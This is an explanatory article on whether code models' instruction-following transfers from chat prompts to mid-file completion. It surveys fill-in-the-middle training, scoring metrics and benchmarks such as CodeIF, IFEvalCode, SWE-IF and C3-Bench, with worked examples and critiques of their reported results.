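# Instruction-following in code models: from chat prompts to mid-file completion

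## Completing code in the middle of a file, and what transfer from chat would mean

A code model is a language model trained on source code as well as ordinary text. The two main ways programmers get code from such a model are describing what they want in a chat message and leaving the cursor somewhere in a file so that the editor can propose the code that belongs there, usually with existing code both above and below. The code before the gap is the prefix, the code after it is the suffix, and the code that should fill it is the middle.

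In both chat and mid-file completion, people may want to control how the code works, such as "use recursion" (an implementation constraint), or how much the model writes, such as "only the loop" or "exactly three lines" (a scope constraint). Developers train chat models heavily to follow such requests when they arrive in a message. It is less clear whether this obedience transfers to filling a gap in a file, partly because "transfer" can mean several things. Distinguishing these meanings requires some background on how models fill gaps, what chat training adds, and how researchers score the result.

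### How a model learns to fill a gap

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends only on what came before. This makes it hard to fill a gap, because the suffix comes after the gap. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, got around this by rearranging the training data, without changing the model's design. They cut a document at two random points into prefix, middle and suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker in front of each piece. The model then trained on the rearranged document in the ordinary way, predicting each next token, so it had already seen both the prefix and the suffix when it reached the middle. An end marker followed the middle, so the model also learned to stop where the new code meets the suffix.

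The method is called fill-in-the-middle (FIM), and the markers for the three pieces are called FIM tokens. Earlier projects had used similar rearrangements. The 2022 paper added a systematic study of whether the training has drawbacks, and is the usual reference for the method.

Take a small Python function that adds up deposits and subtracts a fee. The loop is missing, and the programmer wants it to filter out negative numbers. With the FIM tokens put into words, the input looks like this:

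```
(marker: the prefix begins)
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    entries = []
    # filter out negative numbers
(marker: the suffix begins)
    entries.append(-fee)
    return sum(entries)
(marker: the middle begins)
```

The model continues from the last marker. A good answer is three lines long and then stops:

```python
    for amount in amounts:
        if amount >= 0:
            entries.append(amount)
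```

The instruction sits in a comment because this format has no other place for it, though a later training method adds a marked section for instructions. Comments in real code often describe the lines that follow them, which gives a model some basis for following the instruction. But FIM training only rewards the model for reproducing the original code, not for following instructions.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without FIM. Rearranging half of the documents did not measurably harm ordinary left-to-right writing, a result they called "FIM for free". *CodeGen2* (2023) reports an attempt to reproduce this result in which the score on a standard coding test fell by about one point. FIM may therefore do some harm, but the effect is small.

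In the 2022 paper, the researchers also tried to add FIM to a model trained without it, using sixteen combinations of settings. Only the most aggressive combination caught up with a model trained on FIM from the start, and it needed 50 billion tokens beyond the original 100 billion. FIM is apparently much easier to learn early than late. Chat training comes late and mostly uses text in a different format, so it might damage the skill. This result doesn't prove that it does, since keeping a skill may be far easier than acquiring one.

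### Chat models and their templates

A model that has only learned to continue text and code, with or without FIM, is a base model. To make a chat model, also called an instruct or instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and responses. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for code models.

These pairs follow a fixed format called the chat template, in which special markers separate the system prompt (standing directions about the model's role or output), the user's instruction and the response. When someone later uses the model, software puts their message into the same template and adds the marker that opens the response, and the model continues from there.

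A chat prompt for infilling shows the two pieces of code and asks in words for the third. For the deposit function, the message might be:

```
Write the missing code in this Python function.

Code before the gap:
def net_deposits(amounts, fee):
    entries = []

Code after the gap:
    entries.append(-fee)
    return sum(entries)

Filter out negative numbers. Return only the missing code.
```

If a FIM input is wrapped in a chat template, the model has had little or no practice with the resulting format unless its developers trained for that combination. In a FIM input, the marker for the middle comes last and the code follows immediately. A chat template has to end with the marker that opens the response, so wrapping the input puts chat markers between the middle marker and the place where the model starts to write.

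A change of format alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Bavarian and colleagues trained one model only on documents that put the suffix before the prefix. It solved 58.6% of single-line gaps in that order but only 2.3% when the prefix came first, even though the code was the same and the markers were familiar.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the chat template conflicts with FIM tokens. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, hold that the template "structurally conflicts" with the tokens and rules out using them directly. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023) makes the milder claim that instruction markers and FIM tokens might override each other. The milder claim seems right, because researchers can leave the template out. When Chang and colleagues gave chat models FIM inputs without it, many still filled a large share of the gaps.

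Leaving the template out has its own price, though. The instruction loses the place where chat training taught the model to look for one, and it goes back to being a comment. A chat prompt keeps that place but has to explain the gap in words. Zhang and colleagues tried three such explanations: a plain request, a story about a code review, and a form with labelled slots. All three spell out things that FIM tokens convey by position, such as writing only the missing part and leaving the surrounding code alone. (Their own proposal lets the chat model answer with a search-and-replace edit instead.)

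### Working code and obedient code

Here is an answer that works but disobeys:

```python
    for amount in amounts:
        entries.append(max(amount, 0))
```

Given the amounts 10, −4 and 5 and a fee of 1, the function correctly returns 14, and it returns the correct total for any list of whole numbers. But it replaces the −4 with a zero instead of filtering it out, so a programmer who later uses the list to count deposits will get the wrong count. Adherence means whether the code does what the instruction says, regardless of whether the code works, and this answer fails only on adherence.

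The opposite failure looks like this:

```python
    for amount in amounts:
        if amount >= 0:
            entries.append(amount)
    entries.append(-fee)
```

The loop does what the programmer asked, but the last line repeats the first line of the suffix, so the function charges the fee twice and returns 13. Bavarian and colleagues saw similar failures in their own models, including large ones. A model that doesn't produce the end marker at the right point may copy the suffix and then keep repeating itself. This happens partly because many middles of different lengths would be valid, so no single stopping point is overwhelmingly likely.

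If the model had copied the return line too, the function would have returned 14 again, because Python exits a function at the first return it reaches. The programmer would still have to delete two useless lines.

### Scores

Pass@1 is the share of tasks whose first generated answer passes the unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its results. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives the usual estimate for a task with n generated answers, of which c are correct:

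pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks, and for k = 1 the formula simplifies to c/n. On the deposit function, pass@1 is the reverse of adherence, because the answer that violates the instructions passes and the one that follows them fails. Ordinary unit tests check what a function returns, so they can detect a violation only if it changes the return value.

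Other scores compare the text of the answer with the code that was originally in the gap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, define both of the common ones. Exact match is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit:

edit similarity = 1 − Lev(answer, reference) / max(length of answer, length of reference)

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Suppose the reference condition is `amount >= 0` and a model writes `amount <= 0`. Only one of the eleven characters differs, so the edit similarity is about 0.91, but the function now drops the deposits and keeps the withdrawals. The condition `not amount < 0` follows the instruction fully but scores zero on exact match.

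### The benchmarks that keep coming back

HumanEval Infilling removes pieces of the reference solutions in HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems used in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Bavarian and colleagues count 1,033 single-line gaps, 5,815 multi-line gaps and 1,640 gaps with random boundaries, all scored by unit tests. Researchers still use the benchmark, although it is old and its programs are tiny. *DreamOn* (2026) reports results on it, with each conventional model prompted in the FIM format from its pretraining.

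*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAFIM, a benchmark with 17,720 gaps to fill in Python, Java, C++ and C# code. Each gap is a whole unit of syntax: a block of an algorithm, a condition that controls a loop or branch, or a library call. SAFIM scores the blocks and conditions with unit tests, and the library calls by comparing their syntax with the original code.

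Three others draw on whole repositories, meaning projects with many files:

- CrossCodeEval, by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CrossCodeEval*, has about 10,000 unfinished statements in four languages that depend on code in other files, scored mainly by exact match and edit similarity.
- RepoEval, which accompanies *RepoCoder*, has 1,600 lines, 1,600 calls to a project's own functions and 373 function bodies to complete in Python.
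- ExecRepoBench, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ExecRepoBench*, has about 1,200 gaps from 50 Python repositories and checks the answers with unit tests.

These benchmarks measure whether a model can complete code. Some tasks include a problem description or a helpful comment, but none of the five is designed to test whether a model follows instructions about method or length.

Their scores also need careful interpretation. On ExecRepoBench, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (2023) and Granite-Coder 8B (2024) have almost the same pass@1, 29.5% and 29.1%, but their edit similarities are 43.3 and 1.9. Yang and colleagues take this mismatch as evidence against edit similarity. They may be partly right, but the single-line tasks suggest another problem. On those tasks, Granite-Coder has an edit similarity of 0.0 and still passes 58.8% of the tests. Almost any real line of Python would share a few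 characters with the reference, so the most likely explanation is that the model often inserted nothing and the tests passed anyway. Gong and colleagues guarded against this in SAFIM by keeping a block only if the tests fail without it.

Then there is post-processing, which means trimming a model's output by rule before testing it. For SAFIM's blocks, Gong and colleagues remove the last line of the answer again and again until the rest is a complete block that fits the file's syntax. The effect on models from 2022 and 2023 was very uneven:

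| Model | Pass@1 without trimming | Pass@1 with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 16.4% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 59.7% | 60.8% |

Trimming is reasonable if the aim is to compare how well models write code. CodeGen had no way to signal that it was done, so without trimming its score would not measure its coding ability. But trimming is badly unsuited to testing instructions about scope, because it repairs the fault being tested. Cutting off the second deposit answer after the loop, for example, would turn a failure into a pass. Chang and colleagues raise the related objection that trimmed scores hide how often a model adds redundant code or stray explanations, which programmers see because they get the untrimmed output. They also concede that their own clean-up could not catch every malformed output.

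### Three meanings of transfer

To test whether chat training leaves the ability to fill gaps intact, researchers give the same gaps to a base model and the chat model made from it, with no new instruction needed. Chang and colleagues did this with two model families from 2023 and 2024, and they call the loss they found the "instruction-tuning tax". Such a loss would matter to anyone who builds a completion tool, but it wouldn't show much about how well the model follows instructions. A chat model could follow every comment and still break the code by copying the suffix. The input format also matters, since a model that does badly with a chat prompt may do better with bare FIM tokens, or the other way round.

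A separate question is whether the models that follow instructions best in chat also follow them best in mid-file completion. Anyone choosing a completion model from a chat leaderboard needs to know this. Answering it requires testing a set of models in both settings and comparing the two rankings. The rankings could match perfectly even if every model followed instructions half as often in mid-file completion. They could also match only because stronger models do better at nearly everything, which would not show that instruction-following in particular had transferred.

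Rankings can also change with the prompt. Gong and colleagues give an example with two models from 2022. With the prompts from an earlier comparison, InCoder-6B scored 25.2% on SAFIM's blocks and CodeGen-16B scored 15.2%. When CodeGen got the suffix before the prefix, it scored 25.9%, slightly ahead of InCoder. A weak correlation between the chat ranking and the mid-file completion ranking might therefore come from a badly chosen prompt.

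The remaining question is whether an instruction changes the inserted code as much as it changes a chat answer. I think most programmers who type a comment above the cursor care about this. The quantity to measure is the gain from the instruction, which is a model's score with it minus the score on the same tasks without it.

 

A high adherence score can mislead unless we subtract the score the model gets without the instructions. Suppose a model satisfies the instructions in 90 of 100 chat tasks when it sees them and in 50 when it doesn't, a gain of 40 points. When the same model fills a gap in the middle of a file, it satisfies them in 85 of 100 tasks with the instructions and 75 without, a gain of 10. The two adherence scores are close, but the instructions raised adherence far less in mid-file completion than in chat.

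Surrounding code makes this pattern quite plausible. The function name `net_deposits` suggests that negative amounts don't belong in the total, so some models would skip them even without a comment. An instruction that can't be inferred from the context, such as "use a while loop", is a better test. The wording and the task also have to be the same in both settings, or a difference in gain might only reflect a clearer request in one of them.

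## Chat-style tests of instruction-following in code: CodeIF and IFEvalCode

When people say that a code model follows instructions well, they usually mean that it did well on a test in chat. The tester sends a programming problem with a list of constraints, the model writes a complete program, and a checker goes through the list. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, built such a test with 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, C++ and Go, and presented it in the industry track of ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFEvalCode*, built another with 810 tasks in eight programming languages, each in both English and Chinese. (*CodeIF-Bench* (2025), despite its name, is a separate test in which instructions arrive over several turns of conversation.)

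The published scores for both tests are for models from early 2025 or earlier, but researchers still use the tests. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) reports results on their Python tasks.

### Where the constraints come from

To build CodeIF, Yan and colleagues took problems from two existing benchmarks, McEval and FullStackBench, and wrote 50 constraint templates, such as a limit on line length, a banned keyword or a required class name. They gave GPT-4 each problem with a random list of constraints and told it to fill in the templates' blanks and adapt the list to the problem, deleting as little as possible. The resulting lists were longer than most people would type into a chat message, averaging 12 constraints per task in the easy half and almost 14 in the hard half.

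One real constraint from CodeIF is "Your code should not use if statement for decision making." In the deposit function, a model could obey it like this:

```python
entries = list(filter(lambda amount: amount >= 0, amounts))
```

Models often ignored this kind of ban. Yan and colleagues found `if` statements even in answers to prompts that banned them and asked for dictionaries or one-line conditional expressions instead.

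Six computer science graduates wrote the IFEvalCode tasks, starting from code and documentation they found on websites. The tasks' constraints cover names, syntax, variables, layout and speed, and include "no recursion" and "use list comprehension". Yang and colleagues give the average number of constraints per task as three in one place and five in another.

The annotators also removed questions that half of a group of models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could answer correctly. Low scores on IFEvalCode are therefore partly a result of its design, and an adherence score of 20% doesn't mean that a model ignores 80% of what programmers ask for.

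### Checking by judge and checking by program

In CodeIF, GPT-4 also grades the code. Given the problem, the constraints and the code, it outputs yes or no for each constraint. Three experts graded a sample of 150 answers, and their verdicts correlated with GPT-4's at 0.87, about the same as the experts' correlation with each other (0.85).

That is good agreement, but small errors add up over a long list. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied constraints at random, an answer that met all 13 constraints on a list would get full marks only about 77% of the time. Some constraints depend on fine distinctions. The list comprehension `[a for a in amounts if a >= 0]` contains the keyword `if` but no `if` statement, and CodeIF has separate templates for banning the keyword and banning the statement. CodeIF's metrics don't involve running the code, so a program could satisfy every constraint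 and still crash.

IFEvalCode uses two small programs per task instead, one for correctness and one for adherence. For a factorial function with the constraint "no recursion", a simplified pair might look like this:

```python
import ast

def check_correctness():
    assert factorial(5) == 120

def check_instruction(source):
    function = ast.parse(source).body[0]
    calls = [node.func.id for node in ast.walk(function)
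             if isinstance(node, ast.Call)
             and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)]
    assert function.name not in calls
```

The second check examines the code's structure and fails any function that calls itself. A correct recursive solution passes only the first check, while a loop that starts multiplying from zero passes only the second. It makes sense to score the checks separately because a single pass mark would record both solutions as failures without showing the difference. Programs like these are more consistent than a judge, but they can have loopholes. For example, the second check would miss a function that calls itself through a helper.

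### Meeting every constraint or most of them

Yan and colleagues score each CodeIF answer in four ways and average the results over all tasks. Suppose a task has five constraints: use Python, use a for-loop, name the function `total`, make `total` return an integer, and stay under 20 lines. If the model gets only the name wrong, the verdicts are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the answer meets the constraint and 0 means it doesn't. The fourth constraint depends on the third.

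| Metric | Calculation for one task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete satisfaction | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Soft satisfaction | Constraints met ÷ all constraints | 4/5 |
| Rigorous satisfaction | The same, but a constraint counts only if those it depends on are also met | 3/5 |
| Consistent continuity | Longest unbroken run of met constraints ÷ all constraints | 2/5 |

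The results below are for models available in December 2024 or soon after. "Structural control" is soft satisfaction on constraints about loops, branches and data structures.

| Model | Complete satisfaction | Soft satisfaction | Structural control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% | 72.7% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.4% | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 38.3% | 74.8% | 66.6% |
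| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 36.5% | 73.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.7% | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% |

The best model depends on the metric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied the most complete lists, but DeepSeek-V3 satisfied more constraints overall.

The two columns together also show that missed constraints tend to cluster in the same answers. If DeepSeek-V3 missed constraints at random, it would satisfy every constraint in a list of 13 only about 8% of the time, not 41%. Its imperfect answers missed about 30% of their constraints on average, and Claude's missed about half. Some of Claude's answers may therefore have gone wrong altogether, rather than missing just one or two constraints.

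CodeIF has no run without the constraints, so nobody can calculate how much the instruction improves compliance. Comparing base and chat models hints that the gain may be modest for some models. Llama 3.1 8B had a soft satisfaction of 45.2% as a base model and 46.7% as a chat model, while the 70B version rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. But base models can also follow prompts to some extent, so this comparison doesn't measure the gain from the instruction.

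### How far correctness and adherence diverge

IFEvalCode's results for English prompts cover models from 2023 to early 2025. All of them except the Claude and GPT models have public weights.

| Model | Correctness | Adherence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.1% | 18.8% | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5% | 22.6% | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 21.7% | 12.7 |
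| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 20.5% | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 29.9% | 20.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.7% | 16.0% | 10.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 10.0% | 13.1% | −3.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at obeying constraints than at writing correct code. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't really support this, because the scores have no common scale. Adding another constraint to each task would lower adherence without any change in the models. CodeLlama-7B even scores higher on adherence than on correctness.

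Correctness varies more across these models than adherence does, by 33 points compared with 10. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the most working code but followed instructions less often than GPT-4o.

The averages also don't show how often the same answer is both correct and follows the instructions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they allow any share from zero to 22.6%. Yang and colleagues do plot the overlaps for each programming language, and find few tasks where models succeed on both measures in both English and Chinese.

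Some of the numbers look wrong. GPT-4.1 solved 1.0% of the C# tasks, while the tiny Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B solved 9.7%, probably because of a problem with extracting or running the code. DeepSeek-R1 has exactly the same scores in English and Chinese for every programming language, so one set may be a copying error. With Chinese prompts, switching on Qwen3 235B's reasoning mode raised correctness from 27.3% to 31.7% but cut adherence from 20.9% to 2.6%. A real drop that large seems unlikely, and the checker may have mishandled the longer output.

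Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on synthetic tasks with constraints. They report that correctness rose from 29.9% to 40.3% and adherence from 20.7% to 34.2%. However, the trained model's adherence scores for the eight languages average 28.6%, not 34.2%. The training seems to have helped, but adherence may have risen by about 8 points rather than 13.5.

### Stricter checks and newer models

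*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic checks throughout and tests later models. It has 30 instructions, based largely on the rules of a popular Python style checker, and attaches five to each of 2,195 existing problems with unit tests. One instruction limits the number of branches in a function.

On everyday programming tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction 88.8% of the time but all five instructions only 46.8% of the time, the best result among 31 models. GPT-5 led on contest problems with 41.0%. Models followed more instructions when they received them one at a time and could revise their code. In that setting, GPT-5 reached about 50% on both sets of tasks. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) also reports that feedback over several turns substantially raises adherence.

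Adding instructions to a prompt generally made the code less likely to work, an effect that a test of adherence alone would not detect. With five instructions, pass@1 fell by an average of about 6% of its original value. Kimi K2's score fell by 16% on the contest problems, although Claude 4 Opus's rose slightly on the everyday ones.

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) reports how often an answer is both correct and compliant with every constraint. It pairs each of 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints. Strong models met over 90% of individual constraints, but met all of a task's constraints only 39–66% of the time. GPT-4o-mini judged both correctness and adherence without unit tests, so the joint score depends on how well a small model can evaluate code.

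IBM's *PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a number or a word and a chain of operations, then compares the model's results with a program's. One operation replaces each letter with the one before it in the alphabet, so "IBM" becomes "HAL". In the experiments, the operations were given as code, and the model had to work out the results without running it.

This is strict, and almost all of the six models tested, from 2024 and 2025, scored zero on the longest chains. The best reached 28%. Claude 4 Sonnet got over 65% of individual operations right, even difficult ones, but never got a complete chain right in the hardest setting. PACIFIC tests whether a model can trace code accurately, and doesn't have it write a program. Tracing is useful for programming, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would avoid recursion when asked.

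*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores. In July 2026, 12 models were tested as coding agents, which inspect files, edit them and run commands. The rules came from system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and users. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the applicable rules, GPT-5.5 83.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.4%. These figures count individual rules, so they aren't comparable with SWE-IF's scores for complete sets of rules.

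Huang and colleagues also tried to distinguish following a rule from doing what the model would have done anyway. They ran tasks without a rule to see what models did by default, and used their own judgement where they had no such evidence. They then scored models on the rules that go against the default. Every model did worse on these, but only by 3.6 to 7.4 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 still followed 78.6% of them.

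This is good evidence that recent models change their behaviour when told to, though it isn't quite a measure of the gain from the instruction. The main weakness is that a GPT-5.2 judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), another test of agents, also combines the two methods, using scripts to check exact constraints and a model to check those that need judgement.

### When the answer has to fit a gap

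In CodeIF, IFEvalCode and SWE-IF, the model writes a whole answer. IFEvalCode supplies the opening line of a function or class, but the model writes everything under it. If a constraint rules out one approach, the model can reorganize the rest of the program around another. It can add a helper function, change a variable from a list to a dictionary, and stop when the program is complete.

When a model fills a gap, the surrounding code already determines many of these choices. The deposit function creates a list called `entries` before the gap and appends the fee to it after the gap. If the instruction is "use a set" and the model turns `entries` into one, the program will crash, because Python sets have no `append` method. If the model obeys an instruction to call its list `kept_amounts` and adds nothing to `entries`, the function will return only the negative fee.

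Many constraints from the chat tests therefore need a narrower meaning in a gap, and some stop making sense:

| Constraint | Does it make sense inside a gap? |
|---|---|
| Use or avoid a kind of loop or branch | Yes, if the gap covers the whole loop or branch |
| Use or avoid a keyword or function | Yes, for the new code |
| Limit the length or number of lines | Yes, counting only the new lines |
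| Avoid recursion | Yes, if the gap covers the code that would make the call |
| Use a particular data structure | Only if the code around the gap can work with it |
| Follow a naming style | Only for names that the new code introduces |
| Meet a speed requirement | Only if the gap contains the part that determines the speed |
| Name a function or set its parameters | No, if its opening line is already in the prefix |
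| Define a class, interface or package | Only if the declaration belongs in the gap |
| Import a library | Usually not, because imports normally go at the top of the file |
| Choose the programming language | No, the file has settled it |
| Add an explanation after the code | No, plain text would break the program |

Constraints on structural control apply most naturally to mid-file completion, but they make up only 14% of the constraints in CodeIF, while those on classes, interfaces and files make up 23%. Structural control was also the weakest of the eight categories for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For choosing a completion model, CodeIF's structural control score is more useful than its overall score.

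A high score in chat is good evidence that a model can interpret an instruction like "use a while loop" and follow it when it also writes the rest of the program. A model that fails at this in chat will probably struggle when filling a gap in a file as well. But a high chat score doesn't show whether the model can follow the instruction while fitting its code to names and data it didn't choose, or whether it will act on the same words in a comment above the cursor.

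Scope constraints are even less well covered. CodeIF sets upper limits on the number of lines, but none of its templates requires exactly three lines, the rest of a half-written line, or a loop and nothing after it. A model can meet an upper limit by being brief. No code follows a chat answer, so a chat test can't show whether a model repeats the suffix. Testing that requires a gap with code on both sides, as in C3-Bench, the benchmark from *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026).

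## C3-Bench: how obedience inside a gap is tested

C3-Bench, short for Controllable Code Completion Benchmark, attaches written constraints to code that has to fit between a prefix and a suffix. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Alibaba and other institutions introduced it in January 2026 in *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM*. It has 2,195 Python tasks, each with a prefix, a suffix, an instruction and a reference middle. (SWE-IF also has 2,195 problems, which is a coincidence.)

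The researchers call C3-Bench the first benchmark for instruction-guided code completion, though research on the problem had already begun. Four months earlier, *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) had proposed a way to train models to follow instructions when they fill a gap.

### What the instructions control

Of the tasks, 1,286 have an implementation constraint and come with unit tests. The other 909 have a scope constraint and no unit tests. The table shows how the researchers divide both groups further, with made-up instructions for the deposit function as examples.

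| Type of constraint | Tasks | Example for the deposit function |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation: structure | 111 | Collect the deposits in a separate list first |
| Implementation: algorithm | 502 | Sort the amounts from high to low and stop at the first negative one |
| Implementation: control flow | 547 | Use a while loop |
| Implementation: parameters | 126 | Write a helper with a `minimum` parameter that defaults to 0 |
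| Scope: part of a line | 97 | Finish only the current line |
| Scope: several lines | 467 | Write exactly three lines |
| Scope: one statement block | 345 | Write only the for block |

All of these make sense inside a gap, a clear improvement on the chat tests. Algorithm and control flow account for 82% of C3-Bench's implementation tasks, while CodeIF covers them only thinly.

Some of the groups are small, though. A model that scores 50% on the 97 part-of-a-line tasks has a margin of error of about ±10 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 97)), so modest differences between models on that group could be due to chance.

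### Several correct answers for one gap

The researchers took single-file Python programs from public benchmarks and cut them along the syntax tree, which represents code as nested units such as functions, loops and conditions. In the deposit function, such a cut could remove the whole loop or just its condition, but never the end of one line and the start of the next. SAFIM's gaps follow the same principle.

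A gap with a single reference solution is a poor test of whether a model follows an implementation constraint, since the model may write the requested code even without the instruction. So the researchers had several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite the missing code. They asked for at least three versions that took very different approaches but behaved identically, including in edge cases, error handling and performance. They kept the versions that passed the unit tests, then wrote and checked an instruction for each one, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help with the writing.

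Scope tasks don't need alternative versions, because the cut determines what to ask for. If the cut removes the body of a loop, the instruction can be to write that body.

Writing the instruction after the code ensures that each instruction has at least one working answer that satisfies it, provided the unit tests are good. CodeIF can't guarantee this because it draws its constraints at random.

Having several instructions for the same gap also limits how well a model can score by ignoring them. Suppose a gap has three instructions and no answer can satisfy more than one. A model that ignores the instructions will write the same code each time, so its adherence can be at most 33%. The limit is higher if one answer can satisfy several instructions.

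The drawback is that the instructions can read like summaries of finished code. One asks for recursion and also specifies how to record what is needed to reconstruct a path, whereas a programmer in a hurry would probably just type "use recursion". Two instructions for another task name the same shortest-path algorithm and differ only in the order in which it visits the remaining points, and one includes detailed pseudocode. Following instructions that detailed is closer to translating them into code than to interpreting a short comment.

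### Three searches through a labyrinth

One of the paper's examples is a program that looks for two routes through a labyrinth. Both must begin in the same room and end in the same room, but they can't share any rooms in between. If no such pair of routes exists, the program prints "Impossible". In outline, the file looks like this:

```
PREFIX   DFS(room): look for an end room that two routes can reach

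GAP      the function that finds one route to the end room

SUFFIX   get_path(room): trace a route back, room by room
         read the map
         use DFS to choose the end room
         for each room next to the start:
             if DFS_get_path(room): save the route
         print the routes
```

The benchmark has three instructions for this gap:

- **Iterative depth-first search.** The program follows one passage as far as it can before it backs up and tries another. A loop keeps a stack of rooms to visit and always takes the newest.
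- **Recursive depth-first search.** The search goes equally deep, but the function calls itself for each new room, so the programmer doesn't have to manage a stack.
- **Breadth-first search.** The program looks at all the rooms one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. It keeps a queue and always takes the room that has waited longest.

The third instruction is a much more informative test than the first. The prefix already contains an iterative depth-first search (DFS) with a stack, so a model could satisfy the first instruction without reading it, by imitating the code around the gap. The third conflicts with both the code in the prefix and the name `DFS_get_path` in the suffix.

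That name can also mislead a model. Even if the model writes a breadth-first search, it must name the function `DFS_get_path`, because the suffix refers to it by that name.

In *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM*, the reference middle for the breadth-first version names its function `BFS_get_path`, but the suffix calls `DFS_get_path`, so the program crashes.

A tiny labyrinth reveals further faults. It has three rooms, with one-way passages from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, in that order. From room 1, the two correct routes are 1–2–3 and 1–3. Tracing the printed code by hand gives these results:

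| Reference middle | Result |
|---|---|
| Iterative depth-first search | 1–2–3 and 1–3 (correct) |
| Recursive depth-first search | 1–2–3 twice |
| Breadth-first search, as printed | Crash |
| Breadth-first search, with the name corrected | 1–3 twice |

The recursive version records that it reached room 3 from room 2 and never clears that record, so the program traces the second route back along the first. The breadth-first version stops as soon as it reaches room 3, before recording how it got there.

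The filtering should have removed both versions. Weak unit tests could have let the recursive version through, since it fails only on some maps, but the breadth-first version crashes on every labyrinth that has a solution, so even weak tests should have caught it. The printed code may differ from the code in the benchmark, or the filter may have missed some broken versions.

One example with a broken reference doesn't justify dismissing all 1,286 tasks. Unit tests determine pass@1, so a working answer can still pass when the reference is broken. But the references also help judge adherence, and a reader can't assume that they all work.

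Even if both searches were correct, the recursive one could crash on a long route that the iterative one would handle, because Python limits recursion to about 1,000 levels by default. A model may therefore fail a unit test because it followed the instruction.

### Completing only the for block

In the paper's example of a scope task, the program predicts energy consumption. The prefix loads the data, selects three features and ends with the first line of a loop over several ways of splitting the data for training and testing. The suffix fits a different kind of statistical model to the full dataset. The instruction is to "just complete the for statement block", with no additional code.

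The reference middle splits the data, fits a linear regression, makes predictions, prints the error and then stops. A code model that went on to fit the second statistical model would be writing sensible code, but it would duplicate the suffix and violate the instruction.

A program can check this without a judge. A simplified check for a loop that isn't inside a function might look like this:

```python
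import ast

def stays_in_loop(prefix, middle):
    expected = ast.parse(prefix + " pass").body
    actual = ast.parse(prefix + middle).body
    return len(actual) == len(expected)
```

The check turns the unfinished prefix into a complete program using `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, and then counts the statements at the outermost level. Everything inside the loop belongs to a single outer statement, so the count rises only when the answer adds code after the loop.

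The same check accepts `pass`, which would leave the programmer with a loop that does nothing. C3-Bench has no unit tests for these tasks, so an answer can satisfy the scope constraint without doing anything useful. The reference middle has a similar small fault. It is meant to print the number of the current split but refers to the function that makes the splits, so Python prints a technical description of that function instead.

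Adding unit tests to some of the scope tasks would show how often models stop in the right place and also write working code.

Instructions about the number of lines are even easier to satisfy without writing good code. If a model can do the job in one line but has to write exactly three, it can split a single expression across three lines. This would pass a line-count check, and arguably it should, since the programmer asked for three lines.

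### How C3-Bench scores the answers

Each model gives one answer per task. For the models with public weights, the researchers used greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely next token, and capped the output at 1,024 tokens. Before scoring chat models' answers, they extracted the code from its Markdown blocks. This mild post-processing removes explanations outside the code block, which Claude and DeepSeek models often added, but it doesn't repair code that runs past the end of the gap.

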